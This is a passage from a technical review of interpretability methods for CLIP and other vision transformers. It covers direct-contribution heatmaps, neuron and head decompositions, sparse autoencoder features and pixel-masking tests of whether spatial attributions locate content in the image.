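| Crops and patch similarities, same vectors | 65.6 | 41.3 | 32.4 | 28.7 |
| Crops and patch similarities, separate vectors | 75.0 | 51.8 | 35.3 | 32.3 |

Adding the second target to the same vectors improved segmentation by about 3 points but lowered naming scores by 3 to 4 points. With separate vectors for the two targets, all four scores rose. Wang, Chen and colleagues suggest that spatial similarity and alignment with text conflict when a single set of features has to provide both. This would also help explain why patches group well in CLIP's middle layers but are easier to name correctly from its deep layers.

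The results don't show how much of the gain comes from the local target, because the last row also changes the attention and removes the residual connection. The comparison covers only regions, so it doesn't measure how much fine-tuning reduces accuracy on whole-image classification. The content loss depends on each region's pooled vector, which barely changes if tokens swap places within the region. It trains a region's patches to describe the region together, but it doesn't require each token to describe its own patch. The similarity loss is stricter because it compares individual patches.

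### Separate weights for class and patch tokens

A vision transformer applies the same matrices to the class token and the patch tokens, even though only the class token has to summarise the image. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, suspect that this sharing harms the patch tokens. In DINOv2 and DeiT-III, they found that the normalisation layer before attention sharply reduces the similarity between the class token and the patch tokens, but leaves the patch tokens similar to one another. The two kinds of token have their largest values in different components, increasingly so with depth. The normalisation layer can rescale each component separately, so the networks have apparently learned to separate the two kinds of token even though both pass through the same weights.

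The researchers then trained models in which the two kinds of token have separate weights in some layers but still attend to each other. These are the results for a large DINOv2 model, tested with simple trained readouts. The segmentation and depth results are each averaged over three benchmarks, and a lower depth error is better.

| Separate weights for | Extra parameters | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Segmentation (mIoU) | Depth error |
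|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 85.4 | 64.5 | 1.232 |
| Normalisation | 0.05% | 85.1 | 65.6 | 1.178 |
| Normalisation, and queries, keys and values in the first third of the blocks | 8% | 85.2 | 66.6 | 1.165 |

Segmentation improved by 2.1 points while classification fell by 0.2, so patch features can improve without much harm to the image vector. Segmentation scored 65.7 when all the layers in the first half of the blocks had separate weights, but only 64.5, no better than the original, when all the layers in the second half did. If CLIP behaves similarly, some of what weakens its patch features starts well before the last block.

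Keeping the class token away from the patches was less successful. CaiT, an older design, adds the class token only for the final two layers. Trained in the same way as DINOv2, it scored 43.5 on ADE20K, compared with 45.7 for the standard design, and its ImageNet accuracy was 1.3 points lower. With an added attention bias that suppresses high-norm tokens, the gap on ADE20K shrank to 0.9 points and CaiT did slightly better on Cityscapes. It is therefore unlikely that the class token's presence alone degrades the patches.

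None of the experiments used CLIP, but DeiT-III, which trains on class labels alone, is closer to it than DINOv2, which trains its patches directly. Separate weights raised the segmentation scores of the base-size DeiT-III by 0.9 to 1.8 points and lowered its ImageNet accuracy by 0.1, but did not help the large model. Marouani and colleagues think this is because nothing in DeiT-III's loss guides the patches, which become less useful for segmentation and depth during training. Similarly, longer training generally makes the maps more inverted in OpenCLIP. However, the segmentation and depth scores come from trained readouts, which can compensate for a reversed sign, so they measure the information in the patch tokens and not whether a map is inverted.

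Newer image-text encoders also treat local features as a goal. The main finding of *Perception Encoder* (Bolya and colleagues, 2025) is that the best visual embeddings are not at the output of the network, which agrees with the measurements on CLIP in which the middle layers separate categories best. Tschannen and colleagues (2025) present SigLIP 2 as having better localisation and dense features than its predecessor, and Marouani and colleagues list it beside DINOv3 among models with excellent local and global representations. Schaffer and colleagues tested neither Perception Encoder nor SigLIP 2, so it is an open question whether these encoders' patch maps are aligned with the image or only contain more information that a trained readout can use.

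## What does a heatmap of a component's contributions show?

CLIP's final patch tokens match text poorly and have no effect on the image vector. The image vector is a sum, so a heatmap can bypass those final tokens by showing how much of the vector each attention head took from each patch token it read. Gandelsman and colleagues introduced such maps for CLIP, and the maps localise objects much better than the patch-text readout does. However, they assign each token's content to that token's position, even though the content may have come from another part of the image.

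### Splitting the image vector into direct contributions

Each block adds two vectors to the class token, an attention output a^l and an MLP output m^l. If the class token starts as z_0^0, then after L blocks it is

$$z_0^{L}=z_0^{0}+\sum_{l=1}^{L}a^{l}+\sum_{l=1}^{L}m^{l}$$

The attention output is itself a sum over the H heads and over all the tokens that the class token attends to:

$$a^{l}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=0}^{N}\alpha_i^{l,h}\,\mathrm{LN}(z_i^{l-1})\,W_{VO}^{l,h}$$

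Here z_i^{l−1} is token i as it enters block l, LN is the normalisation at the start of the block, and α_i^{l,h} is the weight that the class token gives to token i in head h. The matrix W_VO combines the head's value matrix with its part of the layer's output matrix. Multiplying each term by the final projection P gives the direct contribution of token i through head h in layer l:

$$c_i^{l,h}=\alpha_i^{l,h}\,\mathrm{LN}(z_i^{l-1})\,W_{VO}^{l,h}\,P$$

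Apart from some constants, the image vector is the sum of these contributions, plus the projected MLP outputs and the projected starting state of the class token. Each contribution has the same dimension as a text vector, so its dot product with the vector for "dog" gives a score. The scores of all the terms in the sum add up to the score of the whole image.

In ViT-L/14, the last four layers alone produce 4 × 16 × 256 = 16,384 such scores for one image and one text. Adding them up over all positions gives one score per head. Adding them up over all layers and heads gives one score per position, which is a token heatmap. Without either sum, each head has a heatmap of its own. A small example with two heads and two patches shows what the sums can hide (the numbers are invented scores for "dog"):

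| | Dog patch | Grass patch | Head's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Head B | −0.03 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Position's total | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The token heatmap is flat even though head A clearly favours the dog patch and head B the grass, so a token heatmap can't show what any single head does.

Many CLIP models normalise the class token once more before the projection. This step subtracts the mean μ of the token's numbers, divides by their spread σ, multiplies by a learned vector γ and adds another, β, so it is not linear. Gandelsman and colleagues run the model on an image, record μ and σ, and treat them as fixed. The step then becomes a multiplication, which they absorb into P, plus a constant vector, which they divide equally among all the contributions.

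Every position gets the same share of the constant, which shifts the zero point of a token heatmap but keeps the positions in the same order. If two patches score 0.03 and 0.01 and each share is −0.02, the second patch goes from positive to negative. A map that colours positive scores red and negative scores blue therefore depends partly on this convention. For their segmentation test, Gandelsman and colleagues also subtract the average heatmap over all ImageNet class names, so the map for "dog" shows how much higher each position scores for "dog" than for the average class.

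### How much of the image vector the maps cover

A token heatmap leaves out the MLPs, so it would be of little use if they supplied much of the image vector. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this on OpenCLIP models by mean-ablation, replacing terms in the sum with their averages over many images and measuring the drop in ImageNet accuracy. Replacing the direct contributions of all the MLPs lowered accuracy from 70.2 to 67.0 per cent for ViT-B/16 and from 75.3 to 74.1 per cent for ViT-L/14. Replacing what the class token takes from itself through attention lowered accuracy by less than a point in ViT-B/16.

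They then replaced the direct contributions of the attention layers, starting with the first. Accuracy hardly changed until they reached the last four layers, where it dropped sharply. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) used the same kind of ablation and also concluded that the attention layers account for most of CLIP's match with text.

Early layers can have almost no direct contribution and still determine which content ends up at which position. The ablation removes only what an early layer writes directly into the class token's sum. It doesn't alter the patch tokens, so the last four layers can still use everything the early layers did to them.

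Gandelsman and colleagues developed an algorithm called TextSpan to describe individual heads. It starts with 3,498 short image descriptions written by ChatGPT and finds the one whose direction in the embedding space captures the most variation in a head's output across images. It then removes that direction from the outputs and the remaining descriptions, and repeats the search. ViT-L/14 still reached 72.8 per cent accuracy when each head's output was limited to the directions of 60 descriptions and all the other terms were replaced by their averages. The top descriptions for some heads had a clear theme, such as shapes, colours or places, while those for other heads had no obvious theme.

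A test on the Waterbirds dataset supports some of these labels. Its images show water birds and land birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land, and CLIP often misclassifies a bird on the wrong background. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the contributions of the heads labelled as location heads with their averages. With ViT-L/14, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 47.7 to 72.9 per cent. When they did the same to ten randomly chosen heads, the best of five random choices reached 57.7 per cent. This is evidence about which heads carry background information, but it doesn't test where in the image that information came from, because the ablation changed each head's contributions at all positions together.

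### How well do the maps outline objects?

Gandelsman and colleagues tested the token heatmaps on ImageNet-segmentation, a set of 4,276 photographs with outlined objects. They made a map for the correct class name and applied a threshold to divide the image into object and background. The other methods in the comparison are older ways of drawing heatmaps:

| Method | Pixels labelled correctly (%) | mIoU (%) |
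|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 52.8 | 33.6 |
| Attention rollout | 60.6 | 40.6 |
| Raw attention | 65.7 | 43.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 70.3 | 44.5 |
| Method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf | 69.2 | 47.5 |
| Direct contributions | 75.2 | 54.5 |

The score of 54.5 is not comparable with the segmentation scores in the earlier sections, because here the method gets the right name in advance and only has to separate one object from everything else. If an object fills 40 per cent of the image and someone marks a random half of the pixels as the object, the overlap score is 29 per cent for the object and 38 per cent for the background, so the mIoU is 33 per cent. Layer-wise relevance propagation scores about the same as this random marking, and direct contributions score about 21 points higher.

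The benchmark also tests only the sum over all heads. Gandelsman and colleagues show examples of maps for individual heads. One head of ViT-L/14 responds to geographical locations, and its map for "Photo taken in Paris, France" highlights the Eiffel Tower. Such examples are encouraging, but the summed map can be good even when the maps for individual heads are poor, as in the example with heads A and B.

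*Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test and extended it to parts of objects, such as heads and tails. The maps scored an mIoU of 57.1 for whole objects and 46.2 for parts. The score for parts is weaker evidence than it looks, because a blank map can score nearly as high. If a part covers a tenth of the image, a blank map scores 0 on the part and 90 on the rest, for an mIoU of 45. The maps also labelled only 70.9 per cent of the pixels correctly, while a blank map would label 90 per cent correctly in that case.

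Kazmierczak and colleagues then weighted each head by how well its maps overlap with true outlines in a set of labelled images. They first smoothed the maps to remove high-norm tokens, whose positions they consider uninformative. The weighted maps scored 60.2 for objects and 47.7 for parts. The gain suggests that some heads' maps follow the named thing better than others, although part of the gain may come from the smoothing. The paper calls the weighted map the "object" component and the remainder the "context" component. These names are slightly misleading because the method divides heads rather than positions, so the "object" component also includes most of the background scores from heads with high weights.

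Another of their experiments shows a more basic limit. They compared CLIP's scores for a part's name between photographs of the same class with and without that part, and photographs of a different class that lacks it:

| Dataset | Part present | Part absent, same class | Part absent, other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monuments (MonumAI) | 18.2 | 18.1 | 16.7 |
| Birds (CUB) | 15.6 | 15.6 | 12.7 |
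| ImageNet | 19.4 | 19.2 | 14.8 |

The scores depend much more on the class than on whether the part is visible. The contributions in a heatmap must add up to the score, so if a photograph still scores 15.6 for "tail" when the bird's tail is out of the frame, that score is spread over whatever is in the frame. A bright region therefore marks something that raises the match with "tail", but it may not be a tail.

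### Why contributions localise better than final patch tokens

On COCO, *TraceCLIP* compared direct contributions with final patch tokens. It summed each patch's contributions across the heads of one layer and compared the result with the object's name. Pointing accuracy again measures whether the best-matching patch lies inside the object's box, and region accuracy measures whether the average vector inside the box is matched to the right name.

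| Vector | Pointing, ViT-B/16 (%) | Region, ViT-B/16 (%) | Pointing, ViT-L/14 (%) | Region, ViT-L/14 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final patch token | 19.9 | 11.3 | 14.0 | 8.7 |
| Value vector, last layer | 21.8 | 8.4 | 26.4 | 7.4 |
| Contribution, fourth-to-last layer | 38.4 | 7.9 | 60.8 | 35.8 |
| Contribution, third-to-last layer | 60.9 | 25.5 | 60.9 | 32.9 |
| Contribution, second-to-last layer | 62.7 | 37.0 | 64.9 | 42.8 |
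| Contribution, last layer | 65.7 | 43.1 | 68.9 | 47.1 |

The first and last rows differ greatly because the two measurements use different vectors. A last-layer contribution comes from the token that enters the last block, which the value and output matrices transform as they do in training. The final patch token is the sum of the residual connection, the patch's own attention update and the MLP's output, and most of the harm comes from the residual connection.

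MaskCLIP uses almost the same vector but counts every head equally, whereas a contribution weights each head by how much the class token attends to the patch in that head. If the scores are cosine similarities, as in *TraceCLIP*'s region test, the length of a contribution has no effect, so attention changes the score only through the relative weights of the heads. A patch can therefore match the object's name very well even if the class token hardly attends to it.

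*TraceCLIP* attributes the contributions' advantage over value vectors to the class token's attention, but the output matrix may matter more, since this test may have left it out of the value vectors. The segmentation test included the output matrix, and last-layer contributions there averaged 25.6 per cent mIoU with ViT-B/16, slightly below the 26.3 per cent for value vectors. The class token's attention weights therefore seem to add nothing when the task is to name each patch from a list.

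The heatmaps of Gandelsman and colleagues use dot products, so the length of a contribution affects them. These maps outline objects even though the class token attends mostly to global patches, because a heavily attended token contributes little to the score for "dog" if its transformed content has little to do with "dog". If the token raises the scores of all class names equally, subtracting the average map removes its effect.

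A map of attention weights is also a poor substitute for a map of contributions in language models that take images as input. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) removed image tokens to see which ones the model needed to name an object, and many tokens with high attention weights were unimportant.

### Where a head reads content, and where the content came from

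The index i in a direct contribution refers to a token that enters an attention layer. In the last layer of ViT-B/16, that token has already been through eleven attention layers, each of which may have added content from other patches. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) note in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* that the token in their own version of the method belongs to the component's input, not to the input image.

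In a simplified example, an image has one patch of dog and one of grass, and each patch's token holds a single number, its evidence for "dog". At the start, the dog token holds 4 and the grass token holds 0. An early attention layer copies three quarters of the dog token's evidence to the grass token, which then holds 3. In the last layer, the class token gives a weight of 0.2 to the dog token and 0.8 to the grass token.

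| Patch | Evidence from own pixels | Evidence in the token at the last layer | Class token's weight | Direct contribution | Amount that came from the patch's pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 4 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Grass | 0 | 3 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0 |

The heatmap correctly assigns three quarters of the score to the grass token in the last layer, since 2.4 of the 3.2 comes from that token. But all of the evidence came from the dog's pixels. If the attention weights stay the same, replacing the dog with more grass lowers the score from 3.2 to 0, while changing the grass to sand leaves it unchanged.

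The opposite error is harder to notice, because people are less likely to check a heatmap that looks plausible. Suppose the early layers instead copy evidence from a lead and a food bowl to the dog's token, and the class token then takes the evidence from that token. The heatmap outlines the dog perfectly, although some of the score came from pixels outside the dog. The map would look the same if the dog's own pixels had supplied all the evidence.

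The contributions add up exactly to the image vector, but this doesn't show that the heatmap locates content in the image, since the sum would be just as exact for an untrained network. Swapping the dog's token and the grass token before the last layer would leave the image vector unchanged but move the bright spot to the other patch.

In tests by Baxevanakis and colleagues, a single ordinary OpenCLIP token was often enough to classify the image, so tokens all over the image seem to contain content from elsewhere. But large transfers from the object to the background seem to be the exception in CLIP, at least for the main object in an ImageNet photograph. If most of the class token's evidence for an object came from the background, the token heatmaps could hardly outline objects as well as they do. The benchmark is much weaker evidence about content that moves within an object or from the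 background to the object, because such movement can leave the outline intact.

Even at the last layer, a token's contribution doesn't measure how the score would change if the token were removed. The attention weights add up to one, so each token also affects the weights of the others. Suppose the dog token has a value of 4 and a weight of 0.3, and the grass token has a value of 0 and a weight of 0.7. The grass token contributes nothing to the score of 1.2, but removing it would raise the dog token's weight to 1 and the score to 4.

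These limits narrow what a head's map can show, but the map is still useful. In the Eiffel Tower example, it shows that the head drew content matching "Paris" from the tokens over the tower. The tests in the next section address whether that content came from the tower's pixels.

### Following the content one step further back

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, extend the analysis to individual MLP neurons. A neuron's direct contribution to the image vector is negligible, but it also changes the patch tokens, from which later attention heads take content. If neuron n in layer l has activity p_i at token i and adds p_i w_n to that token, its second-order effect is

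$$\phi_n^{l}=\sum_{l'=l+1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=0}^{N}p_i\,\alpha_i^{l',h}\,w_n\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,P$$

In OpenAI's ViT-B/32, these effects were largest for neurons in layers 8 to 10 of 12. Each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2 per cent of images. Approximating each neuron's effect with a single direction in CLIP's image-text space hardly lowered accuracy, although in layer 9 that direction explained only 48 per cent of the variance. Gandelsman and colleagues segment an object by choosing the neurons whose directions match its name and averaging their activity at each position. They report better segmentation than with their earlier token heatmaps.

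The second-order effect still follows only the direct route from token i to the class token. In the example above, suppose a neuron wrote the evidence of 4 into the dog's token before the copying. Its second-order effect includes the 0.8 that the class token receives directly from the dog's token but not the 2.4 that arrives through the grass token. The map would mark the right patch but account for only a quarter of the neuron's influence. For a neuron that becomes active on the grass token after the copying, the map would mark the grass, as before.

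The paper also shows that adding up contributions and intervening on a network can give different results. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the second-order effects of all neurons in layer 9 with their averages, ImageNet accuracy fell to 29.6 per cent. When they instead replaced the neurons' activity and let the rest of the network respond, accuracy fell only to 52.3 per cent. They attribute the difference to self-repair, in which later parts of a network compensate for a missing component. A component with a large contribution may therefore matter less than its heatmap suggests.

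### CLIP's ResNets

The decomposition depends on the class token being a plain sum of what the layers add to it. CLIP's ResNets don't have this property, because they apply a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, after each residual addition. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, therefore decompose only the attention layer at the end:

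$$M(I)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=0}^{K}\alpha_i^{h}\,z_i\,W_{VO}^{h}$$

Here z_i is the output of the last convolutional layer at position i, plus a position embedding, and z_0 is the average over all positions. They then split each term into one part for every pair of a neuron and an attention head, where a neuron is one of the numbers in z_i.

One of their main findings is that a pair's contribution always lies along a single direction in the image-text space, but this follows from the formula, because each pair adds some multiple of one fixed row of W_VO. Replacing the contributions with a one-dimensional version left ImageNet accuracy at 70.7 per cent, while the same replacement for whole neurons lowered it to 66.9. The sparsity of the pairs is more informative, since replacing the least important 80 per cent of them with their averages lowered accuracy by only about 5 points.

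For segmentation, Bu and Gandelsman select the 20,000 pairs that best match a class name. They multiply each neuron's activity map by the corresponding head's contribution map and add up the products. On Pascal Context, where the method has to choose among many classes, the results with the ResNet RN50x16 were:

| Method | mIoU (%) |
|---|---|
| Query-query plus key-key attention | 22.2 |
| MaskCLIP | 22.8 |
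| Neuron maps only | 16.5 |
| Head maps only | 24.7 |
| Neuron maps multiplied by head maps | 26.2 |

Combining the two kinds of map corrects some of the errors in each. In one photograph, the neuron maps for "dog" also highlighted a cat, and multiplying them by the head maps reduced the highlighting on the cat. The head maps alone did slightly better than MaskCLIP, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention weights, because the method also favours heads that match the class name.

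In the ResNet, the class token attended extremely strongly to the last image token, in the bottom right corner, whatever the photograph showed there. Bu and Gandelsman found this in every case they looked at, and the input tokens had no unusually large values that would explain it.

In a ResNet, no attention layer comes before the one that the method decomposes, so the kind of copying in the dog example can't occur. But convolutions mix neighbouring positions, and over many layers a position can come to depend on a large part of the image. A ResNet heatmap, too, therefore shows where the attention layer found the content, and tracing that content to particular pixels would require going back through the convolutions.

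### Vision transformers other than CLIP

Balasubramanian and colleagues automated the decomposition for other vision transformers. Their algorithm works backwards from the final representation, splitting every linear step into a sum and stopping when it reaches a nonlinear step. Most of these models have no text encoder, so the researchers also trained a linear map for each component to convert its contributions into CLIP's image-text space. They trained the maps to reproduce CLIP's image vectors and to stay close to rotations, so that the maps don't change which features are strong in a component.

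The conversion makes the text labels less certain than CLIP's own. For a DeiT classifier, on average only 18.5 per cent of a component's ten best ImageNet class names were the same before and after the conversion. A heatmap for "striped" in DeiT depends on the trained map as well as on DeiT.

The token heatmaps nevertheless outlined ImageNet objects better than the older methods did:

| Model | Direct contributions (mIoU, %) | Method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf | Grad-CAM |
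|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 52.9 | 47.9 | 46.3 |
| DINO | 48.6 | 45.4 | 43.1 |
| Swin | 43.4 | not available | 23.6 |
| MaxViT | 42.4 | not available | 17.1 |

The result for DeiT is close to the 54.5 that Gandelsman and colleagues got for CLIP. But in tests by Schaffer and colleagues, the patch-text maps were aligned for the base-size DeiT and inverted for CLIP. The two kinds of map evidently measure different things, and a model with an inverted patch-text map can still have a good contribution map.

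The range of layers to include also depends on the model. Balasubramanian and colleagues removed direct contributions layer by layer, starting from the last. In CLIP and DINOv2, ImageNet accuracy fell to zero after they removed the contributions of a few layers, while in models trained on ImageNet they had to remove those of more than half the layers. A map of the last four layers covers most of CLIP's image vector but could miss much of that of an ImageNet-trained model such as DeiT.

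A token's position means something different in Swin and MaxViT than in CLIP. Swin's attention works within small windows, which limits how far content can travel in each layer. But Swin also progressively merges neighbouring tokens, so each token in the late layers represents a larger area of the image. This may partly explain its lower score, since a coarse map can't follow an outline closely even if every token contains only content from its own area.

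## How can a spatial attribution be tested?

Suppose a heatmap for one attention head marks the tokens over a dog's face. To test whether the content of those tokens came from the pixels of the face, or whether CLIP needs those pixels to recognise the dog, one has to change the pixels and run the model again. The contribution formula doesn't establish either claim, because both are about what would happen if the pixels were different.

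### Why a good outline is not enough

Most evaluations, including those in *TraceCLIP*, compare a heatmap with an outline or box drawn around the object. But for a photograph of a dog, a head that responds to fur, one that responds to any animal and one that responds to whatever is in the middle of the image could all produce the same map. Poor overlap is ambiguous too, because a head may be responding to a leash or a food bowl, which is real evidence for "dog".

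Overlap is also weak evidence of what the model uses. In the theorem by Schaffer and colleagues, models with correct maps and models with inverted maps compute exactly the same outputs.

The claim that a head responds to a region requires evidence that changing the region's pixels alters the head's output more than changing an equal area elsewhere does. The result should hold across many images, with the object in different places, and for more than one way of replacing the pixels. The same standard applies to sparse autoencoder features, which researchers increasingly use in place of heads.

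### Rewriting a token as a few active features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that someone trains on the tokens of a finished model. It turns a token h into a long list of numbers z, most of which are zero, and then tries to rebuild the token from that list:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(h-b)\big),\qquad \hat h=W_d\,z+b$$

Each number in z is the activity of one feature. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features, which is meant to make each feature represent something recognisable, such as feathers or water. Plotting one feature's activity at every grid position gives a heatmap.

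Researchers often apply this method to CLIP's final patch tokens, which can produce untidy maps. *CFM* (2026) describes these tokens as noisy and first smooths them with a small network trained to imitate DINO's patch similarities. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) traces scattered maps to training that treats every token separately, and adds a component that neighbouring patches share. Both changes may help people recognise what a feature represents, but a clean outline is then partly a result of the smoothing, which makes it weaker evidence about the original tokens.

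High-norm tokens can make an autoencoder seem more accurate than it is. In one test in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a single direction accounted for 96 per cent of the variance in a vision model's patch tokens. The autoencoder left only 1.3 per cent of the total variance unexplained, but 34 per cent of the variance in what the paper calls content. With test-time registers, the two figures were nearly equal, at 41 and 43 per cent. Without the registers, only 29 per cent of the autoencoder's features had a close match in one trained from another random seed, so a heatmap may show a feature that a second training run would not find.

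### Where a feature is active, and which pixels activate it

In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) compared where features are active in a CLIP ViT-L/14 with which input patches produce that activity. They trained a sparse autoencoder for each layer on 500 million patches from ImageNet. For each feature, they took the token where it was most active and traced that activity back to the input patches, using a method that divides credit at every layer.

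One feature, named "Despair", was most active on a patch of floor. The tracing pointed to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and the feature was active only when a frowning face also appeared. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026), a later paper from the same group, describes a feature for "three". The patches where it was most active seemed arbitrary, but the tracing marked two dogs and a person in one image and the numeral 3 on a ball in another.

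Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features of each layer by hand. The share whose most active patches did not match the traced pixels was small in the early layers and peaked at about 14 per cent in layer 22 of 24. So for most of these features, even deep in the network, the location of the activity was a reasonable guide to the pixels that caused it. However, they judged the matches subjectively and counted a feature as matching even if some of its evidence came from the surroundings.

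The tracing method is also an attribution, so it must be tested too. Han and colleagues started from a blank image and restored the original patches one at a time, measuring how quickly the feature's activity returned. It returned faster when they restored the traced patches first rather than the most active ones. Kim and colleagues report the same kind of test and say more cautiously that tracing "generally outperforms" ranking by activity. The result is good evidence that the pixels under the most active tokens are often not enough to activate a feature, although a few patches on a blank image are an unusual input for CLIP.

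Finding the right region does not show which of its properties matters. A feature active on a flamingo might respond to its colour, its feathers or its shape. To investigate this, *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) changes a feature's strength in the patch tokens and uses a trained decoder to turn the altered tokens back into an image, making the change visible.

### Features that move when the picture shifts by one patch

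In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) measure "information scope", the area a feature's evidence comes from. A feature labelled "dog" might respond to the whole animal or only to the texture of its fur, and the label doesn't distinguish the two.

Their test for ViT-B/16 works like this:

1. Find the five images that activate the feature most, and resize each to 15 by 15 patches, one more in each direction than the model takes.
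2. Cut out the top-left and bottom-right squares of 14 by 14 patches. The two crops share 169 patches with identical pixels, but each shared patch has a different grid position and slightly different surroundings.
3. Run both crops through CLIP and map the feature's activity on the shared patches.
4. Measure how far the activity has moved relative to the picture.

The distance is the earth mover's distance (EMD), the least work needed to turn one map into the other. If half of a feature's activity moves by three patches and the rest stays put, the EMD is 1.5. Dividing by the diagonal of the shared grid and averaging over the images gives the Contextual Dependency Score:

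$$\mathrm{CDS}=\frac{1}{5\cdot 13\sqrt2}\sum_{m=1}^{5}\mathrm{EMD}\big(M_1^{(m)},M_2^{(m)}\big)$$

The two maps M₁ and M₂ are each scaled to add up to one. A feature that follows the pixels exactly scores 0, and the feature in the example scores 0.08. In all three CLIP models, most features formed a peak at low scores, with smaller peaks at higher scores. Ro and colleagues placed a threshold between them and called the two groups local and global:

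| Model | Features | Threshold | Global features | Global share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 24,576 | 0.14 | 7,247 | 29 |
| ViT-L/14 | 32,768 | 0.20 | 4,881 | 15 |
| ViT-L/14-336px | 32,768 | 0.13 | 10,445 | 32 |

The global features are active mainly on high-norm tokens. In ViT-B/16, their average activity was 83.5 on high-norm tokens and 1.7 on ordinary tokens, while the local features averaged 10.4 and 31.5, respectively. High-norm tokens often move to other patches when the image shifts by a single patch, so a bright spot on one of them is weak evidence about the pixels underneath.

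This is encouraging for maps of ordinary tokens, where local features account for about 95 per cent of the activity in ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, and 85 per cent in ViT-L/14-336px. But a feature can be classed as local without responding to local image content. A feature that is equally active on every patch has the same map in both crops, so it scores 0 however much of the image it depends on. A feature that is always active in the same grid cell, whatever the cell shows, moves by one patch in each direction relative to the picture. In ViT-B/16 it scores 1/13, or 0.08, which is also below the threshold.

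The score also can't detect content that moves consistently. If attention always copies evidence from a dog to the grass beside it, the feature will be active on the same grass in both crops. The thresholds are also loose, since a feature can count as local even if its activity moves by up to 2.6 patches in ViT-B/16 or 4.2 in the larger models. A high score is therefore good evidence against reading a feature's map as a map of local content, but a low score isn't enough to confirm that reading.

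Ro and colleagues then subtracted each group's part of the reconstruction from the tokens and trained new linear readouts on what remained:

| Model and test | Original tokens | Without global features | Without local features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet accuracy (%) | 74.8 | 75.5 | 64.9 |
| ViT-B/16, ADE20K (mIoU, %) | 25.9 | 26.0 | 11.7 |
| ViT-L/14, ImageNet accuracy (%) | 80.8 | 81.3 | 78.3 |
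| ViT-L/14, ADE20K (mIoU, %) | 26.7 | 26.4 | 13.9 |
| ViT-L/14-336px, ImageNet accuracy (%) | 80.7 | 82.1 | 82.9 |
| ViT-L/14-336px, ADE20K (mIoU, %) | 24.9 | 24.0 | 15.5 |

Removing the local features roughly halves the segmentation scores of the first two models and lowers the third model's score by more than a third, while removing the global features barely changes the scores. This fits the idea that the local features contain the information needed to label each position. Part of the difference may be because there are two to six times as many local features as global ones.

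The choice of layer is a more serious limit for heatmaps. Ro and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the final patch tokens, which have no effect on CLIP's image vector. A map of one of these features can show what a patch's output contains, but not what CLIP used to match the image with text. Showing what CLIP used would require features of the tokens that enter the last block, or of an earlier layer.

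### Masking the patches that most resemble the class token

The masking test in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* examines which pixels a model uses. Hiding the patches whose tokens best match the class token, up to 70 per cent of the image, did not reduce accuracy and in some cases raised it by about 1 per cent.

The paper also reports the opposite test, in which hiding the same number of the worst-matching patches reduced accuracy by up to 60 per cent. Both tests hide equal areas, so the amount of missing image can't be the only cause of the loss. The similarity map was almost backwards as a guide to the pixels the classifier needed.

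The model was a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet labels, so the result may not carry over to CLIP. It also may not hold for all maps of such a classifier. When Schaffer and colleagues compared patch tokens with the correct class instead of with the class token, the object scored higher than the background in most of the ViT-B/16 classifiers they tested.

The paper proposes that information about the object spreads into the background, and supports this with results from a smaller model whose attention worked only within small windows. With this restriction, the best-matching patch lay on the object in 59.8 per cent of images, up from 50.1 per cent, and accuracy fell from 72.3 to 63.9 per cent. Long-range attention therefore seems to contribute to the misleading map, although this experiment doesn't trace any particular content from one patch to another.

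Several studies come close to a CLIP version of the masking test:

- The same paper found that the best-matching patch lay on the object in only 39.8 per cent of images for a CLIP vision transformer, compared with 53.9 per cent for a CLIP ResNet. Like the low similarity ranks of object tokens in *CLIP Tricks You*, these are measurements of the map, without any masking.
- *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) masked tokens that attract a lot of attention in the final layers of CLIP ViT-L/14. All 12 of its retrieval scores on two datasets improved, by 0.1 to 2.3 points. But it masked tokens instead of pixels, and other tokens could already have taken content from the masked ones.
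- *AnchorPrune* (2026) discards image tokens to speed up LLaVA-1.5, a language model that sees images through CLIP. It worked better when the tokens it kept first were those with the lowest similarity to the text. The paper warns against concluding that CLIP's similarities are always inverted.
- *ObjectCompose* (2024) masked either the object or the background in the input to CLIP. It chose the pixels from outlines of the object, so the test measures how much CLIP relies on each, but not whether a map identifies the right pixels.

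None of these masks CLIP's input according to similarity with the class token, but that would be a simple extension because only the model would have to change.

### A test for one head's map

The same approach can test the heatmap of a single head. Take a head in one of the last four layers of ViT-B/16 and its contributions to "dog". Let H be the head's total score for "dog", α_i the class token's weight on token i, and s_i the score that the token would contribute with a weight of 1:

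$$H=\sum_i \alpha_i\,s_i$$

1. Mark the 20 patches with the largest contributions, about a tenth of the grid.
2. Replace their pixels, run the whole model again and calculate the head's new score.
3. Restore the image, do the same to an equal area of the same shape elsewhere, and compare the two changes.
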